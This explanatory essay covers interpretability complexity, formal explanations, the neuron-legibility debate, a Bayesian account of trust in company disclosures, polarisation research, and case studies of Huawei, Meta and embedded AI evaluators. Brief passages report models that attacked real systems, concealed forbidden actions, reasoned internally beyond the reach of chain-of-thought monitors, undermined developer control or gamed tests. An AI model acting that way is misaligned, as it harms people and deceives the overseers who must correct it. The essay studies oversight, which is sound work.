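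The set {v₁, v₂, v₃} looks minimal if nodes are removed one at a time. Removing just v₁ makes it output 0, and removing just v₂ or just v₃ makes it output x₁ ⊕ x₂. But removing both v₂ and v₃ leaves v₁, which gives the right answer alone. The set {v₂, v₄} has no smaller working subset because neither node works alone, but it is still twice the size of the smallest circuit.

Binary search quickly finds a quasi-minimal circuit. An engineer lines up a network's 1,000 components in some order and removes the first 500. If the circuit still works, she removes 250 more, and if it doesn't, she puts 250 back. After about ten rounds, she has a working circuit that would fail if she removed the next component in line. Such a circuit must exist because the whole network works and an empty one doesn't.

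The result depends heavily on the order in which she removes nodes. In the toy network, working from v₆ downwards can lead her to {v₁}, the best possible answer. If she starts by removing v₁ instead, every smaller set she tries fails and she ends up with all six nodes. Both answers are quasi-minimal, so the guarantee still allows the entire network as an explanation.

A locally minimal circuit takes more work to find. The engineer goes through the components one at a time, removes each one the circuit doesn't need, and repeats this until no single component can be removed. Hadad and colleagues show that the number of checks grows at most with the square of the network's size, up to about half a million for 1,000 components. In the toy network, this slower method removes v₆ and then always stops at five nodes, although one would be enough.

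A search that removes one component at a time can get stuck because adding a component to a working circuit can break it: {v₁} may work when {v₁, v₂} doesn't. If adding components never breaks a working circuit, a property called monotonicity, then every locally minimal circuit (one from which no single component can be removed) is also subset-minimal (no smaller set inside it works). If a smaller set did work, the engineer could add components back until only one was missing, and the circuit would still work, so that component could have been removed. Hadad and colleagues use this property to say when their algorithms give the stronger guarantee. They also narrow the search for the smallest circuit by using small "blocking" sets, groups of components from which every working circuit must include at least one.

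### Proving that a circuit works

The total computation depends on both the number of checks and how much computation each one takes. Testing a circuit on a few thousand sample images takes little computation, but the circuit can pass every test and still fail on other inputs, as in the interpretability illusions described earlier. Hadad and colleagues replace sampling with verifiers, programs that can prove a statement about a network's output for every input in a continuous region.

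Researchers give the circuit and the full network the same input and use a verifier to check whether any input in a chosen region makes their outputs differ by more than a set tolerance. The region might contain every image that differs from a given photograph by a slight change in each pixel. If no such input exists, the circuit provably matches the network within that tolerance on infinitely many images. Researchers also have to give the removed components some value, often zero or an average, and a circuit that works with one choice may fail with another. A second version of the check therefore covers every value that those components could take for inputs in the region.

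Hadad and colleagues tested their method with a leading verifier, α-β-CROWN, on standard vision models from verification research. The circuits it found came with proofs of robustness. Circuits found by ordinary sampling were much more fragile, and even infinitesimal changes to the input could make them differ from the network.

These proofs cover only images close to the chosen ones, so an exception could exist further away. Exact verification also takes a lot of computation, so verifiers often use rough bounds on the output instead, and may then fail to prove something true. The networks in this field are far smaller than a large language model, and it is less clear what "close" would mean for text, since changing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning.

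### Explaining one decision or the whole model

Another way to reduce the computation is to require an explanation to hold with a given probability instead of with certainty. In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) study probabilistic explanations made of input features. A local explanation concerns one decision, and a global one concerns the model's decisions in general. They find that global explanations can take much less computation than local ones, even though they appear to cover more.

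The loan rule from the previous section shows why. It approves anyone with a clean record and either a high income or a guarantor. Suppose the bank's dataset contains one applicant of each of the eight possible kinds. The rule refuses five of them, including a woman with a clean record but no high income and no guarantor. If the bank states nothing about her, a random applicant from the dataset shares her outcome with probability 5/8, or 62.5%. Adding the true fact that she has a clean record makes the explanation worse, because only four applicants match it, the rule approves three of them, and the probability falls to 25%.

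For a global explanation, Bassan and colleagues average this probability over everyone in the dataset.

| Features the explanation mentions | Refused woman with a clean record | Average over all eight applicants |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5% | 53% |
| Record | 25% | 81% |
| Record, income | 50% | 87.5% |
| Record, income, guarantor | 100% | 100% |

Average agreement never falls when the bank adds a feature. The new feature divides each group of matching applicants into smaller groups. Agreement may drop in one of them, as it did for this woman, but it rises enough in the others to offset the drop.

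Because the global measure is monotone, a regulator can find a subset-minimal global explanation by removing features one at a time. Suppose she accepts 80% and starts with all three features. Dropping the guarantor leaves 87.5%, and dropping the income as well leaves 81%. She stops there because dropping the clean record would leave only 53%, so the record alone is the explanation. With 100 features she needs only 100 checks, each a comparison of decisions already on file, so the method works just as well for a neural network as for a decision tree. Bassan and colleagues prove that it takes polynomial time on any fixed dataset. They can also find a global explanation whose size is within a constant factor of the smallest.

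Local explanations are harder to compute. Finding a subset-minimal explanation that guarantees the prediction with a chosen probability is NP-hard for neural networks and, as earlier work showed, even for decision trees. Bassan and colleagues also rule out any bounded approximation to the smallest such explanation. For decision trees, the same task takes only polynomial time if the explanation must guarantee the prediction with certainty. Allowing a lower probability makes the problem harder because the guarantee is no longer monotonic, so adding a feature to a valid explanation can make it invalid.

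Adolfi and colleagues found the opposite pattern for circuits, where global queries were harder than local ones. The two papers use "global" and "local" for different questions.

| | Adolfi and colleagues | Bassan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of the explanation | Neurons | Input features |
| "Local" | Must match on a known, finite set of inputs | Must account for one decision |
| "Global" | Must match on every possible input | Must be right often enough, on average, over a fixed dataset |
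| Size | As small as possible | Free of superfluous features |

A global explanation over a dataset covers a finite list of cases, so it resembles the local circuit query more than the global one and has the same weakness. If the bank's dataset contains hardly any recent immigrants, an explanation could be right for 99% of applicants and wrong for nearly all of the people the regulator is worried about. It also does little for the refused applicant, who wants to know about her own case. The engineer can help her more by deleting the missed payment and running the model again.

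### Several explanations for one network

A network can also have several correct explanations that contradict each other, and this difficulty remains even with methods that need less computation. The circuit {v₁} suggests that the toy network copies x₂ and ignores x₁. The circuit {v₂, v₄} suggests that it compares the two inputs and then uses x₁ to recover x₂. Both circuits reproduce the output perfectly, and neither has any unnecessary parts.

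Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for competing explanations in networks small enough to list every candidate. They trained the networks on simple logical functions and tried the two main interpretability strategies. One is to isolate a circuit and then work out what it computes. They found several circuits that reproduced the same network, and several interpretations of the same circuit. The other strategy is to start with a possible algorithm and look for a place in the network that behaves like it. Several algorithms fitted the same network, and the same algorithm fitted in several places.

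Preferring the smallest circuit would single out one explanation of the toy network, but not necessarily the most accurate one. Suppose an engineer disables v₄ in the full network. According to the {v₁} explanation, this should change nothing, because v₄ plays no part. But with v₄ disabled, nothing cancels v₅, and the network starts to output x₁. The smallest explanation predicts the output correctly as long as nobody changes the network, which may be enough for a regulator but not for an engineer who wants to repair it. Méloux and colleagues leave open whether an explanation has to be unique. One option they discuss is to accept any explanation that supports good predictions and interventions.

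### Large models in late 2026

Mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal workings of neural networks, long aimed at full explanation, but two leading teams have since lowered that aim. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced that their team at Google DeepMind had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems whose solution would directly help make advanced AI safe, and that it would test its progress empirically. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey described a similar shift at Anthropic. The team had mainly tried to decompose models into interpretable components and describe how these interact to produce behaviour. It now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

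Lindsey's main reasons are about urgency. Developers often monitor a model by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, and this works less well when the model does more of its reasoning internally. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Models have also attacked real people's systems and tried to cover up actions their developers had forbidden, and investigators need to find out why. The team therefore had more pressing uses for its time, but none of this shows that full explanation is impossible.

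Anthropic's Jacobian lens partially explains a model's output by reading out concepts that the model represents in its middle layers. For example, a model asked for the currency of the country where the Colosseum stands might represent "Italy" as an intermediate step without writing it. The lens estimates how small changes in a layer's activity affect later output, averaged over many positions in many texts. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved it by sorting the activity into clusters, estimating the effect for each, and largely discarding the clusters that gave poor readings. The new version picks up intermediate steps more reliably and still takes little compute to run, because it uses just one linear map per layer. It reveals some of what the model represents, but not the whole computation that leads to the answer.

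### Are neurons already legible?

While these teams were moving away from full explanation, Cammarata, a researcher at the AI company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that it might be much closer than they thought. The essay, which caused a stir in October 2026, challenges the main reason for studying networks indirectly. Many neurons appear to have several unrelated functions. The standard explanation is superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same ones. Researchers therefore train a second model, such as a sparse autoencoder, to untangle the concepts, and study that model instead.

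Cammarata helped establish this view and now thinks he misread the evidence. The most famous example was a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. It actually responds to a V shape that both share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article on the essay. Almost none of the neurons in the model's last layer had seemed interpretable. Cammarata then trained versions of the same size on the same data, with ordinary improvements to the architecture, and judged 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret.

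He makes a similar claim about language models. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. His preliminary audit of a newer model, Qwen3-32B, found one main function for roughly 90% of neurons and two related functions for another 7%, with 2–4% not yet understood. He thinks much of the apparent mess comes from neurons that come to respond to related patterns as they learn. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

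Those percentages depend on judgement. A neuron that responds strongly to the *Titanic* responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and a researcher has to decide whether that is one job or several. Cammarata acknowledges this and calls the essay a working hypothesis. The technical companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), is a better test because it tests whether written descriptions of neurons predict when they will fire. It finds that neurons are sparse, concisely describable and predictable. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that, for one type of model, removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised the prediction error by only 2.9%. It also notes that nobody outside the leading companies can tell whether the techniques work on their unpublished architectures.

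Other researchers were less impressed by the essay. In *Media Monitor*'s summary, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch and thinks it doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a top model's inner workings, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic idea of the field. Neel Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken his claims too far, and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

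### What would count as understanding

The estimates of 90% and less than 0.01% probably measure different things. Cammarata is counting neurons that a person can describe, while Hilton is talking about a model's inner workings as a whole. Suppose people can describe 90% of a model's neurons, and some behaviour depends on 100 neurons. If the neurons they can't describe are scattered at random, the chance that they can describe all 100 is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.003%. Hilton is not reported to have reached his figure this way, and real neurons are not scattered at random, but the calculation shows how people could understand nearly every part of a model and still have a complete explanation for hardly any of its behaviour.

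A network can be hard to explain even if every neuron is legible. Each of the toy network's six nodes can be described in a few symbols, yet the network has five subset-minimal circuits that suggest different accounts of how it works. The networks in the hardness proofs can consist entirely of simple, legible logic gates, and deciding whether any input makes such a network output "yes" is as hard as SAT. So Potts has a point about the underlying problems, at least in the worst case. Legible neurons would still help in practice. A researcher could trace circuits in the network itself, without first training a second model that might distort it, and could make sensible guesses about where to look. Researchers would have to test whether those guesses are usually right, since this can't be settled by complexity theory.

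For Cammarata, understanding starts with knowing what a neuron does and why it responds to different things. Tigges and colleagues also require a description to predict the neuron's activity. A full explanation would also have to show how the neurons together produce the model's behaviour on all inputs that matter, including untried ones. Lindsey's team can count a result as a success if it helps to catch a model misbehaving or to find out why it did, even if they know little about the rest of the model.

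That last standard is the easiest to meet and test, but it gives up one of the field's original hopes, that reverse-engineering would help researchers anticipate safety problems in powerful models nobody had built yet. The post by testingthewaters cites a founding paper from 2021 that expressed this hope. A tool that detects concealed reasoning in today's models may miss a kind of misbehaviour that nobody thought to look for, so when it finds nothing, its users can't tell whether the model is misbehaving.

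## Why people may not believe true information about a system

An explanation that is accurate and easy to produce still fails if its audience doesn't believe it. When a bank truthfully tells an immigrant applicant that its neural network ignores nationality, how much she should believe it depends on what the bank would have said if the network did use nationality.

### The arithmetic of distrust

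Call the network safe if it ignores nationality, and let p be the probability that an applicant gives to this before she hears from the bank. Suppose the bank always reports a safe network as safe, and admits that an unsafe one is unsafe with probability h. An unsafe network then gets a "safe" report with probability 1 − h. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives her belief after a "safe" report:

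p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − h))

Suppose 100 of 200 banks have safe networks, so p = 0.5, and all 100 report "safe". If h = 0.9, 10 of the banks with unsafe networks also report "safe", so the report is true in 100 cases out of 110, or 91%. If h = 0.1, 90 of the banks with unsafe networks report "safe", and the report is true in 100 cases out of 190, or 53%. Two applicants who agreed beforehand and reason correctly can therefore differ widely in how much they believe the same true report, because one thinks the bank would admit a fault and the other thinks it would hide it.

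A "safe" report multiplies the odds that the network is safe by 1/(1 − h). This factor is 10 for the trusting applicant and about 1.1 for the distrustful one, who would need 22 independent reports to become as confident as the trusting applicant is after one. Repeated reports from the same bank aren't independent, because a bank that hid a fault last month will probably hide it again this month.

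The number h depends on competence as well as honesty, because the bank must find a fault before it can admit it. If the bank would find only half of all faults but would admit every one it found, h is 0.5, and a clean report raises an applicant's belief from 0.5 to only 0.67. An outside inspector who wants people to believe a clean result must therefore be able to find faults and free to report them.

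Admitting a fault can make later good news more believable. Suppose an applicant thinks the bank is equally likely to be candid (h = 0.9) or evasive (h = 0.1). If the bank admits that one of its other models was unsafe, she should become 90% sure that it is candid, which raises her expected value of h from 0.5 to 0.82. A "safe" report on the next model would then raise her confidence that the model is safe from 0.5 to 0.85, rather than to the 0.67 it would have reached without the admission.

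### How a poor economy turns people towards their own group

The formula doesn't explain why one applicant expects candour and another expects concealment. Bryson looks for part of the answer in polarisation. *Polarization under rising inequality and economic decline* (Stewart, McCarty and Bryson, 2020) presents a mathematical model of how people come to avoid those unlike them. In *Posts in 2020*, Bryson (2020) credits the model entirely to Stewart and says she replicated his work with a simulation of individual agents.

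The model divides a population into two equal groups. Each person repeatedly chooses whether to interact with someone from their own group or the other one. Interactions within a group succeed more often because similar people coordinate more easily, but successful interactions with outsiders yield more because the partners combine more varied knowledge. In the main simulations, an interaction within the group always succeeds and yields 0.5, while one with an outsider succeeds with probability 0.6 and yields 1. Choosing an outsider is therefore better on average, with an expected yield of 0.6 rather than 0.5.

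Each person has five dealings. If she keeps to her own group, she earns exactly 2.5. If she deals only with outsiders, she earns 3 on average, but has a 32% chance of earning 2 or less. In a prosperous economy, a bad run does her little harm, so she does best by dealing with outsiders. Now suppose the economy worsens until anyone who earns less than 2.5 loses her home. She should then keep to her own group, because dealing with outsiders carries a 32% chance of losing her home, even though it still pays more on average.

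If the economy worsens further and she needs 3 to keep her home, her own group can never earn her enough, but outsiders will 68% of the time. Stewart and colleagues call this "gambling for redemption". Their model uses an S-shaped curve instead of this example's sharp cut-off, so a person's welfare falls steeply around a threshold, but the reasoning is the same.

People compare themselves with others chosen at random from either group and tend to copy the behaviour of those who are doing better. When the economy declines, those who keep to their own group do better, so others copy them and the whole population can become polarised.

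Recovery is much harder, because members of the other group must also be willing to deal with outsiders. Stewart and colleagues' model multiplies the chance of success by the share of the time that they are willing. If they are willing only 10% of the time, the chance of success falls from 0.6 to 0.06. Even in a prosperous economy, approaching them gives a better average return than staying within one's own group only if they are willing more than five-sixths of the time, since 0.6 × 5/6 = 0.5. Once most people have withdrawn, nobody gains by being the first to return, although everyone would be better off if they all returned together.

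Rising inequality can have the same effect even when average conditions don't change. In one simulation, a tenth of the population is wealthy and the rest face steadily worse conditions. The poorer majority withdraws to avoid risk, and the habit then spreads to the wealthy and persists after inequality falls. Stewart and colleagues conclude that governments should maintain a social safety net so that people never come close enough to ruin to start withdrawing. They think that once polarisation is established, it may take an outside shock such as a war to make enough people change course at once.

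They also compared American states across the presidential elections of 2008, 2012 and 2016. States with more unequal incomes had more affective polarisation, a wider gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and towards the other. The correlation is statistically solid, but it doesn't show that inequality caused the polarisation. Race and education were related to polarisation at least as strongly.

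### From withdrawal to disbelief

The people in this model choose partners and copy habits, but they never receive true or false reports or form beliefs about them. The model therefore can't show that polarisation stops anyone from understanding an AI system. Bryson's conjecture that it does needs separate evidence.

The formula suggests one way to make the connection, though this is also conjecture. People learn how candid a source is mostly by dealing with it, or with others who have. An applicant who never deals with banks or their staff has little chance to discover that her value for h is too low. Her distrust would then persist for much the same reason as polarisation does in the model, because only the dealings she avoids could correct it.

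A stronger claim is that people protect their group identity by misreading facts that threaten it. In the best-known experiment, published in 2017 as *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, Dan Kahan and colleagues showed Americans a small table of results for a skin cream. Of 298 patients who used the cream, 223 got better, as did 107 of the 128 who didn't. Many people see that 223 is the biggest number and conclude that the cream works. But only 75% of its users improved, compared with 84% of the others, so the data suggest that it does harm.

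Other participants saw the same numbers presented as data on whether crime rose or fell after a ban on carrying concealed handguns. The researchers also swapped the labels, so that for some people the correct answer supported gun control and for others it counted against it. People who were good with numbers did much better than others on the skin cream problem. On the gun control problem, they did better mainly when the correct answer suited their politics, and the gap between the two political camps was widest among the most numerate people.

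Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand tested that result on a large random sample of Americans in 2023 and found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning. Their finding doesn't settle whether people misread unwelcome data, but it undermines the claim that numerical skill makes them more likely to do so. If that claim were true, it would weaken Bryson's expectation that a better-educated public will make transparency easier.

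Even the basic bias is hard to establish. Tappin, Rand and Gordon Pennycook pointed out in 2020 that political groups usually hold different beliefs before an experiment starts. Someone who already has good reason to think that gun bans reduce crime may reasonably look harder for a mistake in a table suggesting the opposite. Under the formula, two people with different values of p will disagree after the same report even if they reason perfectly and trust the source equally.

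Other experiments found that people do change their beliefs in response to unwelcome facts. In *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019), Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter gave more than 10,000 Americans corrections to politicians' false claims on 52 issues, and found that none of the corrections made people believe the false claim more strongly. In *Persuasion in Parallel*, Alexander Coppock found that information usually shifts supporters of different parties in the same direction and by similar amounts. These results fit the formula, in which a "safe" report leaves belief unchanged when h is 0 and never lowers anyone's belief that the system is safe.

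In most of these experiments, the facts came from researchers with no obvious stake in the answer, whereas facts about an AI system often come from the company that sells it. The experiments are therefore better evidence of whether people resist inconvenient facts than of whether they discount a source with a stake in the answer. A hiring experiment that Stewart and colleagues describe is more relevant to how people judge sources. Americans with a party allegiance chose the job candidate from their own party 80% of the time, and did so at high rates even when that candidate was less qualified. If people judge sources of information the same way, they could care more about an auditor's politics than the auditor's competence, but the experiment didn't test this.

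Trust in AI companies is low. In a report published in April 2025, the Pew Research Center found that 59% of American adults had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. So did 55% of the AI experts it surveyed, which makes it unlikely that the public's distrust comes mainly from ignorance. In another Pew survey that year, covering 25 countries, a median of 53% of people trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China. Within the United States, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to trust their own country to regulate AI effectively. These surveys didn't measure whether low trust in a company or government leads people to disbelieve true statements.

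### Opening Huawei's source code

The Chinese manufacturer Huawei is one of Bryson's examples of a distrusted company. British telephone operators wanted to use its equipment, but the government feared that the equipment might help China spy on British networks or disrupt them. To win Britain's confidence, Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury in 2010, where engineers with British security clearances examined its products and their source code. Huawei paid for the centre and employed the engineers. From 2014, an oversight board led by British intelligence officials reported on their work each year.

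The board reported in March 2019 that the engineers had found 70 full copies of four different versions of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, in the software for one base station. Some were old and had publicly known weaknesses. The board concluded that it could give only limited assurance that Britain could manage the long-term risks. It attributed the defects to poor engineering, and the National Cyber Security Centre did not believe that they resulted from interference by the Chinese state.

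Even with complete access to Huawei's source code, the engineers could have been inspecting the wrong code. Network equipment runs binary code, which a computer produces from source code in a process called building. Huawei's build process was so untidy that the engineers had trouble confirming that the source code they read had produced the software in British networks.

The centre did raise h in the formula. Engineers on Huawei's payroll found embarrassing faults and the board published them, which would have been unlikely if Huawei had controlled the results. But this made the public more confident in the inspectors, whose findings gave people less reason to be confident in the equipment.

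The arrangement also depended on Huawei's products staying much the same. In May 2020, the United States restricted Huawei's access to chips made with American technology. The National Cyber Security Centre expected Huawei to redesign its products around unfamiliar components, and was no longer confident it could manage the risk. In July, although nobody had announced finding a deliberate back door, the government told operators to stop buying Huawei's 5G equipment by the end of the year and to remove what they had by the end of 2027.

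### Meta's election studies

Before the 2020 American election, Facebook's parent company, now called Meta, invited outside academics to study how Facebook and Instagram affected voters. The academics took no pay from the company, registered their plans in advance, and had the final say over the papers' content. Meta's staff handled the users' raw data, which the academics couldn't see for privacy reasons. The first four papers appeared in *Science* and *Nature* in July 2023.

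In one of these studies, the researchers showed some users the newest posts first, instead of the usual ranking, for three months. These users spent less time on the platforms, but the researchers found no significant change in their political polarisation. The credibility of this result depended heavily on the academics' independence, since Meta had an obvious interest in it.

Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, was the project's independent observer. He considered the research rigorous and trustworthy, but said it had "independence by permission" and didn't recommend the project as a model for future work. The academics depended on Meta's staff to tell them what data existed and how the company's systems worked, so they couldn't ask about data or systems they didn't know existed.

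In a 2024 critique in *Science*, Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out that Meta had introduced 63 emergency changes to its news feed around the election, and found that users' exposure to misinformation fell by about a quarter. Users with the ordinary feed were therefore seeing less misinformation than usual during part of the experiment. The comparison can be accurate for those months and still provide little evidence about how the algorithm works in normal times.

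Readers could therefore trust every academic on the project and still have reason to doubt the general conclusion. Bryson noted that academics check Facebook-funded work with extra care, and in this case they did expose a problem. But that happened only a year after publication, and most of the public doesn't follow disputes in scientific journals.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In autumn 2026, two leading AI companies began to let outside evaluators work inside them. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, promised in September to give a team of them "employee-like access", and Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar promise. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable, but some of the evidence about its models would help malicious actors or competitors. The evaluators see that evidence and publish their conclusions,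 so the public can rely on their candour instead of the company's.

Anthropic's main evaluator is METR, a non-profit that assesses advanced AI models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received equipment and workspace from Anthropic. Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists them as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

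The terms differ considerably. The table compares METR's first large assessment at Anthropic with two of the projects at OpenAI. Its sources are Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), which quotes several of the terms.

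| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size and length | About two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Question | How much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control | How well OpenAI's tests detect deception and similar behaviour |
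| Access | About fifteen staff interviews; internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use | Selected models, training data and records of suspicious behaviour; some staff | A handful of models, including their raw reasoning; selected tests and records |
| What the company can keep out of the report | Any non-public information | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Non-public information, and all results on models used only inside OpenAI |
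| What the evaluator can say about this | That Anthropic removed material, and whether the findings depended on it | How the removals affect its conclusions | Whether the restrictions affected its conclusions |

METR and Transluce took no payment for this work, though the companies paid for the computing. Anthropic also uses the consulting firm Accenture, which it pays. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better.

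The last row of the table describes a useful safeguard, the evaluator's right to announce that evidence has been removed. If a company could remove evidence secretly, readers would have to suspect gaps in every report. When the evaluator announces the gaps, readers learn where they know less than the evaluator does. They still can't see the missing evidence, so they have to take the evaluator's word for what it means.

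METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice its earlier rate, but disclosed that the company had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that in an earlier exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, removed material was not important to METR's conclusions except where noted.

In November, Liam Byrne, the chair of a British parliamentary committee, wrote to Anthropic about the removals. White (2026) replied for the company on 4 December, in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, that it could not give the committee the full report or the missing information because these could help other AI developers speed up their work. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Readers who don't trust METR therefore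 have little to check, even though the report contains important information about Anthropic.

Readers have some reason to think the evaluator METR is candid. In its August risk report, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR could also read the private version. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that a factor above 2 seemed plausible. METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement matched Anthropic's best estimate but left out how close it was to 2, which outsiders learned only because METR had seen both versions.

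METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also disagreed with Anthropic about whether the models of mid-July had crossed a threshold that Anthropic had set as an early warning. METR thought they might have, though it agreed that they posed a low risk of catastrophe. This public disagreement should raise an audience's value for h, but a verdict that a model was dangerous would raise it more, because even an evaluator that was too close to the company might feel free to differ on a point that didn't affect the overall conclusion.

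Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too close to AI companies. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of these companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts staff from AI laboratories. Gyges points out that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. He also considers METR too small for the task and notes that Anthropic can revoke its access at any time. METR's findings, published after Gyges wrote in mid-September, show that it is willing to criticise Anthropic in public. But METR has no legal right to keep its access, so readers can't know whether it would be as frank about a finding that might lead Anthropic to end that access.

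Critics of OpenAI's program have focused on how little the evaluators can see. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Von Arx thinks interviews matter because employees "tell you what you're missing", and Meta's academics lacked that kind of help.

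Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it another way. This guards against rumour but gives OpenAI some control over what employees can reveal. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so publicly. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme, since nobody forced OpenAI to set it up, but thinks it falls short of what Altman promised.

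The public will learn nothing from Transluce about how the models that OpenAI uses only internally performed. This restriction is particularly important because those models may be more capable than the released ones. The full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so the assessment could make a system transparent to the committee but not to anyone else.

More access wouldn't remove every reason for doubt, because even an honest evaluator can miss things. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies is premature. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, and a model may do well on a test because training taught it to game it. Nobody knows how many dangerous models the available methods would catch, so nobody can reliably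 estimate h, even for a perfectly candid evaluator. Cotra wants the evidence to be public so that others can judge it and develop better standards.

### When distrust is reasonable

In Bryson's view, trust is a relationship between peers, who cooperate without supervising each other closely. An AI system can't be a peer, and a large company or a government isn't one either, so citizens should demand transparency and accountability from companies and governments instead of trusting them. She would therefore not regard low trust in AI companies as a fault in the public.

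Someone who holds this position can still believe what a company reports. An applicant may dislike the bank and still give h a high value if a false "safe" report would probably come to light and cost the bank a great deal. Her belief then depends on the inspectors and the penalties, not on the bank's character. Bryson suggests linking documentation directly to the software it describes and letting trusted people such as regulators check that the links work, even where the public may not see the code. That would address the problem at Huawei's centre, where inspectors struggled to match the code they read to the software in use. Process audits apply the same idea to how people build and run a system.

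Distrust is a mistake when the audience's value for h is lower than the real one. If banks with unsafe models admit it 90% of the time, an applicant who gives a bank's "safe" report only a 53% chance of being true is too suspicious. If they admit it 10% of the time, she is right, and the applicant who is 91% confident is too trusting. Both applicants use the same formula correctly, so to settle their disagreement they need to know how often companies with faulty systems have admitted it.

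People may also refuse to use a system even if they mostly believe a report about it. An applicant who is 91% confident that a network ignores nationality still sees a 9% chance that it doesn't. She might accept that risk for a small loan but reject it if a refusal would mean losing a home. Someone who largely believes the evaluators of an AI system might reasonably want much stronger evidence if the system could do irreversible harm.

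People can estimate h by counting how many of a company's known faults it disclosed itself and how many emerged through journalists, courts or leaks. If a bank disclosed six of its ten known faults, the estimate is 0.6. The real figure is probably lower, because the count excludes faults the bank has kept hidden.

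## How conflicting goals between people block understanding

People can believe everything they hear about a system and still misunderstand each other because they want different things from it. Honest people with different goals simplify the same system in different ways. People who want to influence a decision also have a reason to be vague or selective about what they know.

### Summaries made for different purposes

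A definition from computer science gives a precise form to Bryson's idea that people simplify according to their goals. In *Less Is Harder Than More*, Simas (2026) asks when an engineer can remove a sensor from a machine without changing any of its decisions. His example is a vehicle controller with two hazard sensors, each reading 0 or 1, and three possible actions. The last two columns of this table add two questions people might ask about the controller.

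| Sensor readings | Best action | Does it continue? | Does it steer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | Brake | No | No |
| 01 | Steer | No | Yes |
| 10 | Continue | Yes | No |
| 11 | Continue | Yes | No |

Simas groups states that have the same best action, or the same set of best actions when several tie, and calls the result the optimizer quotient. Here the groups are {00}, {01} and {10, 11}. This is the simplest summary that preserves every decision, because merging any two groups would combine states with different best actions.

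The same definition applies to people with narrower questions. A colleague who schedules deliveries may only want to know whether the vehicle continues, so her groups are {00, 01} and {10, 11}, and she can ignore the second sensor. An insurer may only want to know whether it steers. His groups are {01} and {00, 10, 11}, and he needs both sensors to tell them apart.

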